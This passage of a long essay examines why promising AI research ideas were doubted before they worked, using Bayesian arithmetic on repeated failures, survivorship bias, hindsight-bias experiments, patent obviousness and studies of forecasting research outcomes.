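The Chinchilla laws are a harder case because the paper's experiments used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, far more than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed. Porian and colleagues' small runs suggest that a capped researcher could still have found the right exponent, but they don't show that anyone would have believed it without a large model to confirm it.

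Barnett admits that his figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full size, which are probably a large part of the real cost. Before a developer spends millions of dollars on a new design, it has to find out whether a promising small result belongs to the next Transformer or the next HybridNorm, and it can't learn that from a paper with one small model. The compute used to develop new ideas is also rising. It grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed real training runs.

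Both studies started from ideas that people had already adopted or at least taken seriously. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who tried one on a small model would most likely have dropped it without publishing, so nobody knows how many such methods exist.

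## Why researchers doubted ideas that later worked

Most researchers who ignored neural networks before 2012 had good reasons. Sutskever, who believed in neural networks and was proved right, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the networks of that time were "not the best method on pretty much anything". He thought it was "pretty rational" to conclude that they were not making progress.

### The competition before 2012

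The main rivals to deep learning combined features designed by experts with a fairly simple classifier. LeCun (2013) describes the usual object-recognition system from 2006 to 2012, which had three stages. The first was a fixed program that described the edges in small patches of a picture, and LeCun notes that it took "considerable efforts by experts" to design. The second grouped these descriptions into common patterns without using labels. Only the.third stage, the classifier, used labelled pictures, from which it learned which patterns went with which object. Speech recognition used a similar method from the early 1990s until 2011.

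The classifier was often a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Its loss has a single lowest value, and the training program is guaranteed to reach it. Deep networks have no such guarantee. In a 2015 podcast transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever said that an optimisation specialist would have seen no theoretical reason for their training to succeed. He recalled that in the early 2000s most people thought gradient descent couldn't train a network with ten hidden layers, and that anyone who tried it got no sensible result. These failures matched the theoretical doubts, but the scale of the starting weights caused them.

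Even the people promoting neural networks admitted to problems. LeCun (2010) warned that backpropagation did poorly on networks with many narrow layers. It worked on wide, shallow networks, but those with a fixed first layer weren't very different from support vector machines. It also worked on convolutional networks, though he said nobody had a good theoretical understanding of why.

In another set of slides, LeCun (2013) lists the notable methods in several fields by date.

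| Task | Other methods | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Matching against stored examples, early 1980s; statistical models of sound, late 1980s and 1990s | 2010 |
| Handwriting | Hand-built features with a classifier, early 1980s | From the late 1980s |
| Finding faces and people | Simple light-and-dark features, 2001 | 1993, 1994, 2005, 2007, 2011 |
| Recognising objects | Edge features with a support vector machine, 2005 and 2006 | 2009, 2010, 2012 |
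| Labelling each part of a scene | Patterns learned without labels, 2009 to 2012 | 2008, 2012, 2013 |

The table suggests that Sutskever exaggerated a little. Neural networks were good at reading handwriting and finding faces long before 2012. LeCun (2006) also claimed that convolutional networks beat kernel machines, such as support vector machines, at general object recognition.

That claim didn't persuade many vision researchers, because the object test came from LeCun's own team, which had photographed toys while varying the angle, lighting and background. Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic, told Hinton that to convince the field he would need results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. This was a fair request, and support vector machines were ahead on those datasets.

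Some of neural-network researchers' own results also gave little support to depth. A report on a 2011 machine-learning conference, on the same blog as *Deep Learning 2012*, describes one paper in which networks with a single layer did surprisingly well. In another, some convolutional designs came close to the best known results with random, untrained weights. A reader could reasonably have wondered what the extra layers and training added. The report also calls "neural" a "once disreputable" word that researchers were only then starting to use again.

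*Deep Learning 2012*, written after that year's results in speech and images, calls deep learning "undeniably worth investigating" for real applications with a lot of data. Opinion changed in about a year. If the doubt had come mainly from prejudice, it would probably have lasted longer after good evidence arrived.

### What five failures should do to a belief

Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 30% chance of being sound, and then sees five attempts fail. How much her belief should fall depends on s, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the idea is sound. An unsound idea always fails, so Bayes' rule gives

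belief after n failures = 0.3 × (1 − s)^n / [0.3 × (1 − s)^n + 0.7]

If a sound idea works in only 10% of attempts, because most attempts get some training detail wrong, it will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Five failures are then weak evidence against the idea, and the researcher's belief in it should fall only to 20%. If a sound idea works in 50% of attempts, it will fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, and her belief should fall to about 1%.

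| Chance that an attempt at a sound idea succeeds | Belief after 5 failures | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Two people can therefore start with the same belief, see the same failures and end up with beliefs that differ by a factor of 15, without either of them reasoning badly. They disagree about the value of s, which nobody knew for a ten-layer network in 2005.

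Someone who thought s was equally likely to be 10% or 50% would end up with a 12% belief that the idea is sound. She should also be about 95% sure that, if the idea is sound, s is 10%. So people who still believe in an idea after many failures may be reasoning correctly when they say that nobody has found the right settings yet, but people who believe in a hopeless idea will say the same thing.

Tomas Mikolov's work on recurrent language models shows how much the chance of a successful training run can vary. He told TU Delft that about 90% of his runs went well on a small standard collection of text, but only about 10% did on larger ones. He assumed his code had a bug and searched for days before finding that the gradients occasionally became enormous and ruined the weights. He fixed this by capping the gradients, a solution he expected any mathematician to find horrible. Without the cap,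 a researcher who planned to give up after five failed runs in a row would have done so 59% of the time on a large collection and almost never on the small one.

Mikolov thinks his program would have beaten the language models of the 1990s by a large margin, even with that decade's computers and data. Nobody seems to have tested this. If he is right, the people who gave up on recurrent networks then were held back more by a lack of know-how than by their hardware.

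The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but research teams copy each other's settings and buy similar computers. If all five attempts failed for one shared reason, they count as a single failure. Belief should then fall only to 28% when s is 10%, and to 18%, rather than 1%, when s is 50%. It therefore matters a lot whether the five teams tried different things.

An idea can be worth another attempt even if it is probably wrong. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the current belief in the idea multiplied by s, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the idea is right. After five independent failures, the next attempt has a 2.0% chance of success if s is 10% and a 0.7% chance if s is 50%. It is worth making if success would be worth more than about 50 times its cost in the first case, or 150 times in the second. A cheap experiment can easily meet that threshold,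 but a supercomputer run usually can't.

### What reviewers objected to

Mikolov has given a first-hand account of the doubts about word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. These lists support a kind of arithmetic. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the closest other word is "queen". When Mikolov suggested this arithmetic to his supervisor during an internship at Microsoft, the supervisor called it a rather silly idea, then changed his mind when he saw it work. Mikolov later joined Google, where a model he trained in hours on an ordinary desktop computer beat an internal one that had taken weeks on many machines.

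He submitted the work to the first ICLR conference, where reviewers rejected it even though the conference accepted around 70% of papers. By his account, one reviewer complained that the model ignored word order. Another wanted him to say more about other people's papers, which he had already cited and which had appeared after his own early work on the idea.

The reviewers were right that the model ignored word order. That would have been a serious fault in a model meant to write sentences, but Mikolov only wanted good word vectors, and he made training so fast by leaving things out. The reviewers could have made a better objection, which was that his test of word arithmetic was too easy. Each of its 19,544 questions has four words, and every word in the test appears in at least two of the four positions. That makes the answers much easier to guess than they would be from a vocabulary of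 300,000 words.

The rejection delayed Mikolov by only a few months. The follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, came out the same year, and a review on its NeurIPS page calls it "a good paper". Its method trained faster and could handle phrases, not just single words. Mikolov blames the lack of early interest on Google's refusal to let him release the code, rather than on the rejection. He kept asking until Google agreed, around August 2013, and interest then soared.

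Mikolov had met much harsher doubt as a student in Brno, where a linguist wrote that his results must be fake and almost got him removed from the PhD programme. The accusation was wrong, but suspicion of very large gains made sense at the time. Mikolov says that language researchers usually tested on private data and released no code, that some compared their models with weak baselines, and that some tuned them on the test set. A huge improvement was therefore more likely to come from an error than from a breakthrough. In 2010 he responded to the doubts by publishing his program. Several people wrote to him claiming to have found a bug that explained his results, but they were all mistaken.

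In 2012, reviewers at a leading computer vision conference raised a different kind of objection when they rejected a paper from LeCun's group. They said that because it used a neural network, it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun protested in a letter to the organisers that the reviewers had treated his system's learning all its features as a fault. A better score wouldn't have answered their objection, because they wanted to understand vision and he was offering a system that worked. People can still reasonably disagree about whether a scientific conference should reward understanding or performance.

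### Ideas with able backers that haven't won

OpenAI released Universe at the end of 2016 to train agents to use games and websites as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy worked on the web-page part. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, that the project had been "way too early". An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward.

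If a task takes ten correct actions, and a random agent has a 1-in-20 chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, which is too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. An agent that gets each action right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts, which is plenty. Language models made this second kind of agent possible because they can predict roughly what a button marked "submit" does before any reinforcement learning.

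Computer-using agents are now commercial products, and developers build them on language models, as Karpathy says they must. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of his interview with Cursor, Schulman also considers Universe the right idea about a decade too soon. Universe failed, but its aim turned out to be achievable. In 2017, it would have been very hard to tell whether the idea was bad or just too early.

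Capsule networks may be another idea that will work later, or they may just be wrong. Hinton and two colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017. It replaces single units with small groups, called capsules, whose combined output describes an object's position and angle as well as whether it is present. The network did very well on digits, but it got 10.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, compared with 6.43% for a residual network in 2015. Convolutional networks in the 1990s also did well on digits and worse on photographs. Researchers still publish capsule networks for small tasks such as analysing medical scans, but no leading vision system is known to use them. Hinton moved on to a related design in 2021.

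Neural Turing machines, which DeepMind introduced in 2014, gave a network a separate memory to write to and read from. The network reads a weighted average of all the memory slots instead of picking one, so backpropagation can work out how the weights should change. It learned to copy and sort short sequences, but training was unreliable and the full design was never widely used. The Transformer uses a similar weighted lookup over earlier tokens, so part of the idea is arguably in today's large language models. Researchers are still working on learned memory. At the end of 2024, a Google team published Titans, whose memory keeps learning while the model reads.

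Spiking networks have gone the longest without succeeding. Their units send brief pulses, as brain cells do, instead of continuous numbers, and on special chips they can use very little energy. Because a pulse either happens or doesn't, gradient descent has no useful slope to follow. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he didn't have high hopes for them, because the people who got them to work did so by imitating ordinary networks. SpikingBrain, a Chinese project from 2025, fits his description. Its developers made spiking language models with up to 76 billion weights by converting an existing Transformer. This shows that spiking networks can run at that size, but not that they learn better than ordinary ones. If they do prove better, it will probably be because they use less energy.

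All four ideas had talented people and money behind them. Karpathy thinks people "kept trying to get the full thing too early", and he gives the Atari work, Universe and his own web-page project as examples.

### Conviction and survivorship

Understanding AI credits the deep-learning boom to three visionaries who persisted despite criticism, Hinton, Li and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". By the end of 2008, two years after Huang launched CUDA, Nvidia's share price had fallen 70%, although the financial crisis must explain much of that. People write about these three because they turned out to be right, which introduces survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only the ideas that succeeded.

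Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ideas are sound, and that a sound idea works only if its backers persist. If the backers of half the ideas, chosen at random, refuse to give up, about 25 ideas will succeed and about 475 will fail despite their backers' persistence. Persistent backers therefore have a 5% chance of being right, the same as anyone else. A historian who studies only the 25 successes will find a persistent backer behind each one, and may wrongly conclude that such people can recognise a good idea.

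In this example, every success required stubbornness, even though stubbornness doesn't indicate insight. The other 25 sound ideas failed because their backers gave up. Survivorship bias is therefore a good reason not to treat conviction as evidence that an idea will work, but it doesn't show that conviction is useless.

Comparing one person's bets partly avoids the problem, because the talent stays the same. Hinton was right about backpropagation, half right about layer-by-layer pretraining, and so far has not been right about capsules. That is an excellent record, but someone who backed capsules in 2017 because Hinton did would not have been proved right yet.

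### Would more conviction have shortened the waits?

In 2010 only a handful of people were working seriously on neural networks for language. If more researchers had believed in the approach, they would have made more attempts. If each independent attempt at a sound idea has a 10% chance of success, five attempts give a 41% chance that at least one works, and 22 give a 90% chance. A larger field could have made 22 attempts in a year or two.

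Extra attempts help only if they can find the missing ingredient. A system like AlexNet had practically no chance of working until the chips and the pictures both existed in 2009, so more conviction might have saved up to three years of the 32-year wait from Fukushima's paper to AlexNet. It might also have saved a year or two on reasoning models, if GPT-4 was already strong enough in 2022. These savings are worthwhile, but small compared with the waits for hardware or data.

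In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi agrees that useful capabilities can't be developed before the groundwork is done, that they tend to follow quickly once it is, and that it may be better to wait if something is extremely hard. But he thinks focused effort can achieve much more than would otherwise have happened, even if it later stalls, and gives the Atari and Universe projects as examples.

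If everyone waited, nobody would do the groundwork, which in 2007 was Li's supposedly excessive dataset. But people who spend ten years on one idea aren't testing others, and the 475 failures in the example above all took time that could have gone to other ideas.

Researchers would do better to make small attempts at many ideas. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* argues that vision research would move faster if people pursued a variety of approaches instead of whatever is in fashion, which by then was deep learning. Understanding AI likewise warns against letting the lessons of AlexNet "harden into dogma". People who now assume that larger models will keep improving could be making the same mistake as those who once assumed that neural networks wouldn't improve.

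Spreading out attempts works best when they differ in whatever might have caused the earlier failures. Old ideas are also worth retrying after conditions change. Five failures on slow computers with badly scaled weights are weak evidence about s on fast computers with good ones, so a researcher whose confidence in an idea had dropped to 1% should move most of the way back towards 30%. Journals rarely publish failures in enough detail to do this properly, because papers reporting that a method failed seldom record the starting weights.

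## Why the ideas look obvious afterwards

Well-scaled starting weights, a shortcut past each block of layers and a reward for the right answer all look simple today, and it is hard to see why they took so long. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said progress has sometimes come from people realising that something had a desirable property all along. He thought a few more such advances were quite likely, and that they wouldn't feel like breakthroughs afterwards because everybody would call them obvious.

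His main example was that a big neural network trained with backpropagation can do many things. Neither the network nor backpropagation was new, but for a long time people didn't see what the two could do together. He described the AlexNet work as "a new understanding of very old things". He treated the Transformer as an exception because it was obvious to almost nobody.

An idea can look obvious afterwards because it draws on an ability the model already had. Chain-of-thought prompting fits this explanation well, since it tripled PaLM's score on grade-school math problems without changing the model's weights. Residual connections fit less well, because plain networks were hard to train at great depth until researchers added shortcut connections.

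Perhaps the ideas really were obvious and the field was slow. To find out, we need to know how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement, and how well people predict which ideas will work when they don't know it.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known early experiments on students in Israel, and described them in the 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave the students a passage of about 150 words and four possible outcomes. The passage described an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814.

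One group saw only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of the four got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. In one version, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
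|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 171%, so the four groups can't all have inferred the right answer from the passage. They all read the same 150 words, and each group thought those words made its own ending more likely.

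Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Hearing an ending raised the estimate of its probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points (range 3.6 to 23.4), which roughly doubled its estimated odds.

The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. According to one sentence in the passage, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1.

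Raising an estimate after learning what happened can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence too. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it. The correct answer was what uninformed students had actually said, and the informed students' estimates were 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an ending gave it 8.7 points more than those who didn't. People who know an outcome therefore overestimate how well others could have predicted it, as well as how well they would have predicted it themselves.

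Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's database of replications lists one success and two failures on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The report of the other failure has a very similar title and describes its result in almost the same words, so both failures may come from the same data.

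Two large meta-analyses have pooled studies of the bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies, and *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95. The usual measure is d, the difference between the averages of the informed and uninformed groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, we can convert d into the share of informed people who give a higher estimate than the average uninformed person. With no bias, that share would be 50%.

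| Source | Evidence | d | Share above the uninformed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | 0.35 (converted from a correlation of 0.17) | 64% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |

The share was slightly over 70% in Fischhoff's first experiment, close to the figure from the successful replication. Hindsight bias is probably real and moderate, though it varies with the task and the people.

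A bias of this size can't by itself make an idea look obvious, so something else must be adding to the effect. Suppose a field has ten equally promising ideas, so that each has a 10% chance of being the winner. Doubling the odds, as in Fischhoff's experiments, raises the winner's apparent chance to 18%, which few people would call obvious. Raising it to 90% would require multiplying the odds by 81.

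### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

The ideas may look obvious afterwards partly because people mean several things when they say they knew it all along. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three levels: distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), felt inevitability ("it had to happen") and felt foreseeability ("I knew it would happen").

Memory is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask people for a prediction and later ask them to recall it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth did this with President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had actually given to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to those that hadn't.

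Few AI researchers wrote their predictions down, so we mostly have to rely on their memories. When Patel asked Sutskever how AI's abilities compared with his expectations in 2015, he first said they roughly matched. He then admitted that he couldn't remember any concrete predictions from then. He did recall making aggressive bets soon afterwards, but thought he might have believed them "only 50% on the inside".

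Roese and Vohs report that the better people can explain an outcome, the more inevitable it seems in hindsight. A surprising outcome can also strengthen this bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Deep learning has many such results. The failure of deep networks puzzled people for years, and the explanation turned out to be a few lines of algebra about variances. Anyone who learns the algebra first will find it hard to see why the failure was puzzling.

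Explanations that seem good in hindsight also tend to include too few causes. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people recognize that the future depends on many causes with many possible effects, but when they look back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and attribute it to a few causes. "GPUs and ImageNet arrived, so deep learning took off" is one such explanation. It is largely true, but it omits the researchers who had both and used support vector machines instead.

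How foreseeable an outcome seems depends partly on how easy it feels to explain. In several experiments, people had to give either two or ten reasons for an outcome. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, apparently because two reasons come easily and people mistake that ease for certainty.

Pride also affects whether people call a result obvious afterwards. After a failure they had some control over, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If that applies here, a vision researcher who spent 2010 improving hand-built features has a motive to call AlexNet a shock, and an onlooker has one to call it obvious. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers.

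It is unclear whether expertise helps. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 one, which used a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation. A more dependable remedy is to consider how the outcome could have been different. In one study, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis of a case had to give a reason why each of the other possible diagnoses might have been right. This reduced their bias but didn't remove it. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

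Knowing a result also affects how much scientists trust it. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to people and found that those who had heard the first result were more confident that further trials would repeat it than those who had only imagined it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful replication, with 608 people and a d of 0.40. A researcher who has just seen a new method win one comparison may therefore be too sure that it will win the next, even though changing the random seed can change the score.

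### Obviousness in patent law

In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field at the time. The judges and juries who decide this already know the invention, and often use it themselves.

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, published experiments on this in 2006. He gave people acting as jurors a problem, such as how to teach someone to throw different baseball pitches, and described what people in the field already knew. Some jurors judged whether a solution would have been obvious from this information alone, while others judged it after also reading the inventor's solution.

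| Problem | Called it obvious without seeing the invention | Called it obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching baseball pitches | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 59% |

An instruction to avoid hindsight made little difference. These gaps correspond to a d of about 1.4 and 1.0 on the bell-curve scale above, several times the average in the meta-analyses. Some of the difference may come from the task, because one group had a particular solution in front of them while the other had to judge whether any solution would have come to mind. But people who read old AI papers are in the same position as the first group. They can see that y = F(x) + x is a simple formula, but the people who needed it in 2014 were looking at a deep network that trained badly, and the formula was one of countless changes they could have made.

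Because jurors can't forget the invention, courts use evidence about obviousness that doesn't require anyone to imagine not knowing it. The Supreme Court listed several kinds in *Graham v. John Deere* in 1966, including a long-felt but unmet need and the failure of others to solve the problem. Both concern people who didn't know the answer. If many skilled people looked for a solution and failed to find it, it probably wasn't obvious, however short it looks on paper. By this standard, good starting weights were not obvious, because many people had tried and failed to train deep networks.

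People's failure to find an idea is weaker evidence that it wasn't obvious if they lacked the tools to make it work. Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1995, because chips were too slow and there were too few labelled photographs, so the fact that nobody did is little evidence about whether the design was obvious. We should count only failures by people who had what they needed, which for image recognition means failures from roughly 2009 to 2012.

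Courts sometimes treat near-simultaneous invention as a sign that an idea was obvious. Highway networks and residual networks, which both use shortcut connections, appeared within months of each other in 2015, so by then the idea was probably within reach of any strong group trying to train very deep networks.

### Picking the better idea in advance

If good ideas are obvious, experts should be able to recognise them before anyone runs the experiment. Jiaxin Wen (not the Wen who compared optimisers), Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked experts which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

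They recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 pairs on topics such as reasoning and long documents. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Most had published on their assigned topic. The team also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the results of 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a program that searched for related papers from before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one method published after that date.

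| Who or what made the prediction | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 | 64.4% |
| The same system on the full test set | 1,585 | 77% |
| The same system on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' vote was correct on 22 of the 45 pairs, about the number expected by chance. The team picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, so the 60% figure is too high.

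With so few pairs, luck matters a lot. The experts' 22 correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%, and the system's 29 with 50% to 77%. Experts may have some foresight, but we can rule out that they would nearly always have known the winner. Luck has much less effect on the system's result on the full test set, which suggests that the descriptions contained useful clues that the experts missed.

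The experts did not even share many hunches. An individual expert agreed with the majority on a pair 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 69% of the time on average, because each person's own toss counts towards it. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematical complexity often misled people when the more mathematical method was the worse one.

Models without the special training did no better than guessing, though the strict scoring counted an answer only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. Training GPT-4.1 on bare results raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but training it on its own written reasoning that had led to correct predictions left it at 48%. Plausible reasons for preferring one method were apparently easy to produce but of little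 use in predicting results, which is a reason to be cautious about plausible explanations of why an old idea was bound to win.

The pairs came from published papers, whose authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the system might have learned to recognise the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues checked for some shortcuts of this kind and found that accuracy didn't depend much on which idea was newer, but they admit they can't rule out others. The 33 unpublished ideas avoid this problem, but the system's 21 correct answers could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs from public leaderboards for the same task.

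Choosing between two similar methods on a few benchmarks is also a narrower task than recognising the next Transformer. A much better method might be easier to spot, but it could also be missed if its first version did worse than its rivals in small tests.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, examined foresight by paying people to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 24. The team assigned each idea at random to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the results out of 10.

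| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas before anyone had carried them out. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, although with only 43 ideas these differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that result is much less likely to be due to chance.

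Reviewers seem to have predicted roughly how good the human ideas would be as a group, since the average effectiveness score hardly moved, but they had much more trouble predicting which ideas would do well. In most cases the correlation between an idea's scores before and after was weak, and for the AI ideas' excitement score it was moderately negative. Predicting the quality of a group of ideas is enough to forecast whether research will progress, but not to pick the winning idea.

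Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out why the scores fell. Reviewers who saw only the plan often assumed that it would work and asked whether success would be interesting. Those who saw the finished project noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures, which the first group had almost entirely overlooked.

Reviewers could see some of those faults only in the finished work. Hindsight may explain others. Fischhoff's students also changed their minds about which facts mattered once they knew the outcome, and a reviewer who sees a poor result has a reason to look for flaws. Separating these two explanations would have required another group of reviewers who saw the full experimental design but not the results.

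The study covers only prompting ideas that one person could test within three months. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The study also isn't independent of Wen and colleagues' work, because the two teams share a member and the unpublished ideas in the prediction test appear to come from this project.

### What later readers really do know better

It would be wrong to dismiss every feeling of obviousness as bias. Later readers do know more, and many ideas really have become easy.

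Fischhoff gives an example that shows the difference between learning from an outcome and hindsight bias. Suppose a judge has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, and the Gurkas won two of them. She should give them a 50% chance in the fifth. If they win it, they have won three out of five, and she can reasonably give them about a 60% chance in the sixth. But if someone asks what chance she gave them before the fifth war, the answer is still 50%, and saying 60% would be hindsight bias.

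Learning and bias can also come from the same mental process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true values. Their estimates for new objects improved, but their memories of their earlier estimates shifted towards the truth. They even misremembered estimates for objects whose true values they hadn't seen. People seem to update what they know about a subject and then use that new knowledge to reconstruct what they used to think.

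Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to make a decision and using it to judge people who didn't have it. A doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray should use that knowledge to treat the patient, but not to conclude that an earlier doctor should have seen the tumour on an older X-ray that looks normal. Similarly, a researcher in 2026 can reasonably scale starting weights correctly without a second thought, but shouldn't conclude that a researcher in 1990 was careless for getting the scale wrong.

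Old ideas are easier partly because we now have the vocabulary for them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever imagined someone starting with the earliest papers on neural networks. That reader would learn that building one is a good idea, because the brain is one, but would still have to work out how to train it. Sutskever called the cost function (another name for the loss function) the big idea here. When Fridman asked whether supervised learning had been a difficult concept to come up with, Sutskever said he didn't know, and added, "All concepts are very easy in retrospect." Students now learn about the loss function in their first lesson, so they never see the problem of training a network without it.

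Modern software also makes these ideas look obvious, because trying one is now so quick that it takes little foresight. A student today can add a residual connection by typing a plus sign, and a library computes the gradients. LeCun and Bottou had to write a simulator before they could test anything, so an idea that now takes an afternoon to try might have taken them months.

Later readers also know that deep networks can train, so they can infer that a failed run probably has a fixable fault. In 2005, the same failure could equally have meant that the whole approach was wrong. This knowledge is probably later readers' largest advantage, and it is easy to forget because it takes only one sentence to state.

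### Testing whether an idea was obvious

A fair test has to remove these advantages. The first step is to pick a date and write down what people knew by then, using only documents from before it. The next is to list the rival ideas that serious researchers were considering at the time. The last is to ask what evidence available on that date would have singled out the winner.

The list of rivals is important because a good argument for the winner proves little if there was an equally good argument for every rival. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. She observed that the relevant signals are easy to sort from the irrelevant ones after the event, but are obscure and have conflicting meanings beforehand. Rivals taken from old papers are better than invented ones, because an idea that somebody worked on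 for years is harder to dismiss.

Three cases from the earlier sections give different results.

| Idea and date | What people knew | Some of the rivals | What could have singled it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting weights, 2005 | Deep networks usually failed to train; a 1998 chapter had given roughly the right scale | Better optimisers, training layer by layer, giving up on depth | Measuring the signal in every layer, on a task harder than digits |
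| A large convolutional network for ImageNet, early 2012 | DanNet had won two contests in 2011; GPUs and ImageNet were available | Better hand-built features, learning features without labels | DanNet's results |
| Rewarding only correct answers to train reasoning, early 2023 | Chain-of-thought prompting worked; STaR had helped a small model | Scoring each step, searching over steps, more human examples | Probably only a long run on a strong model |

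The convolutional network was the closest to being obvious beforehand. People could still doubt that DanNet's success with traffic signs would carry over to 1,000 kinds of photograph, but trying the network on them was clearly a good bet.

The starting weights are a middle case, because the answer was easy to check but it was hard to think of looking for it. For reasoning models, the evidence before the first large runs doesn't seem to favour the approach that won at all, and scoring each step probably looked better.

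The Patel interview is a dated record we can check this against. About a year and a half before OpenAI announced o1, Sutskever told Patel that models were quite good at multi-step reasoning when they could think out loud, and that he expected special training to improve this a lot. In the same conversation, he also called retrieval (letting a model look things up in an outside store) promising, training on more than text very fruitful, and both end-to-end training and connecting separate parts very promising. Patel replied, "Everything is promising." Quoted alone, the remark about reasoning makes it look as if Sutskever had seen exactly what was coming, but the whole interview would not have been enough to decide which of these ideas should get a year's compute.

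## Estimating the time to the next advance

A forecaster may be able to estimate when one of several promising ideas will succeed, even without knowing which. The forecaster can look up how long similar ideas took, work out a yearly chance of success from the years already spent, count the discoveries still needed, estimate when computers will be fast enough, or ask experts. The answers can differ by decades, so it helps to try all the methods on one example.

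### A system that learns on the job

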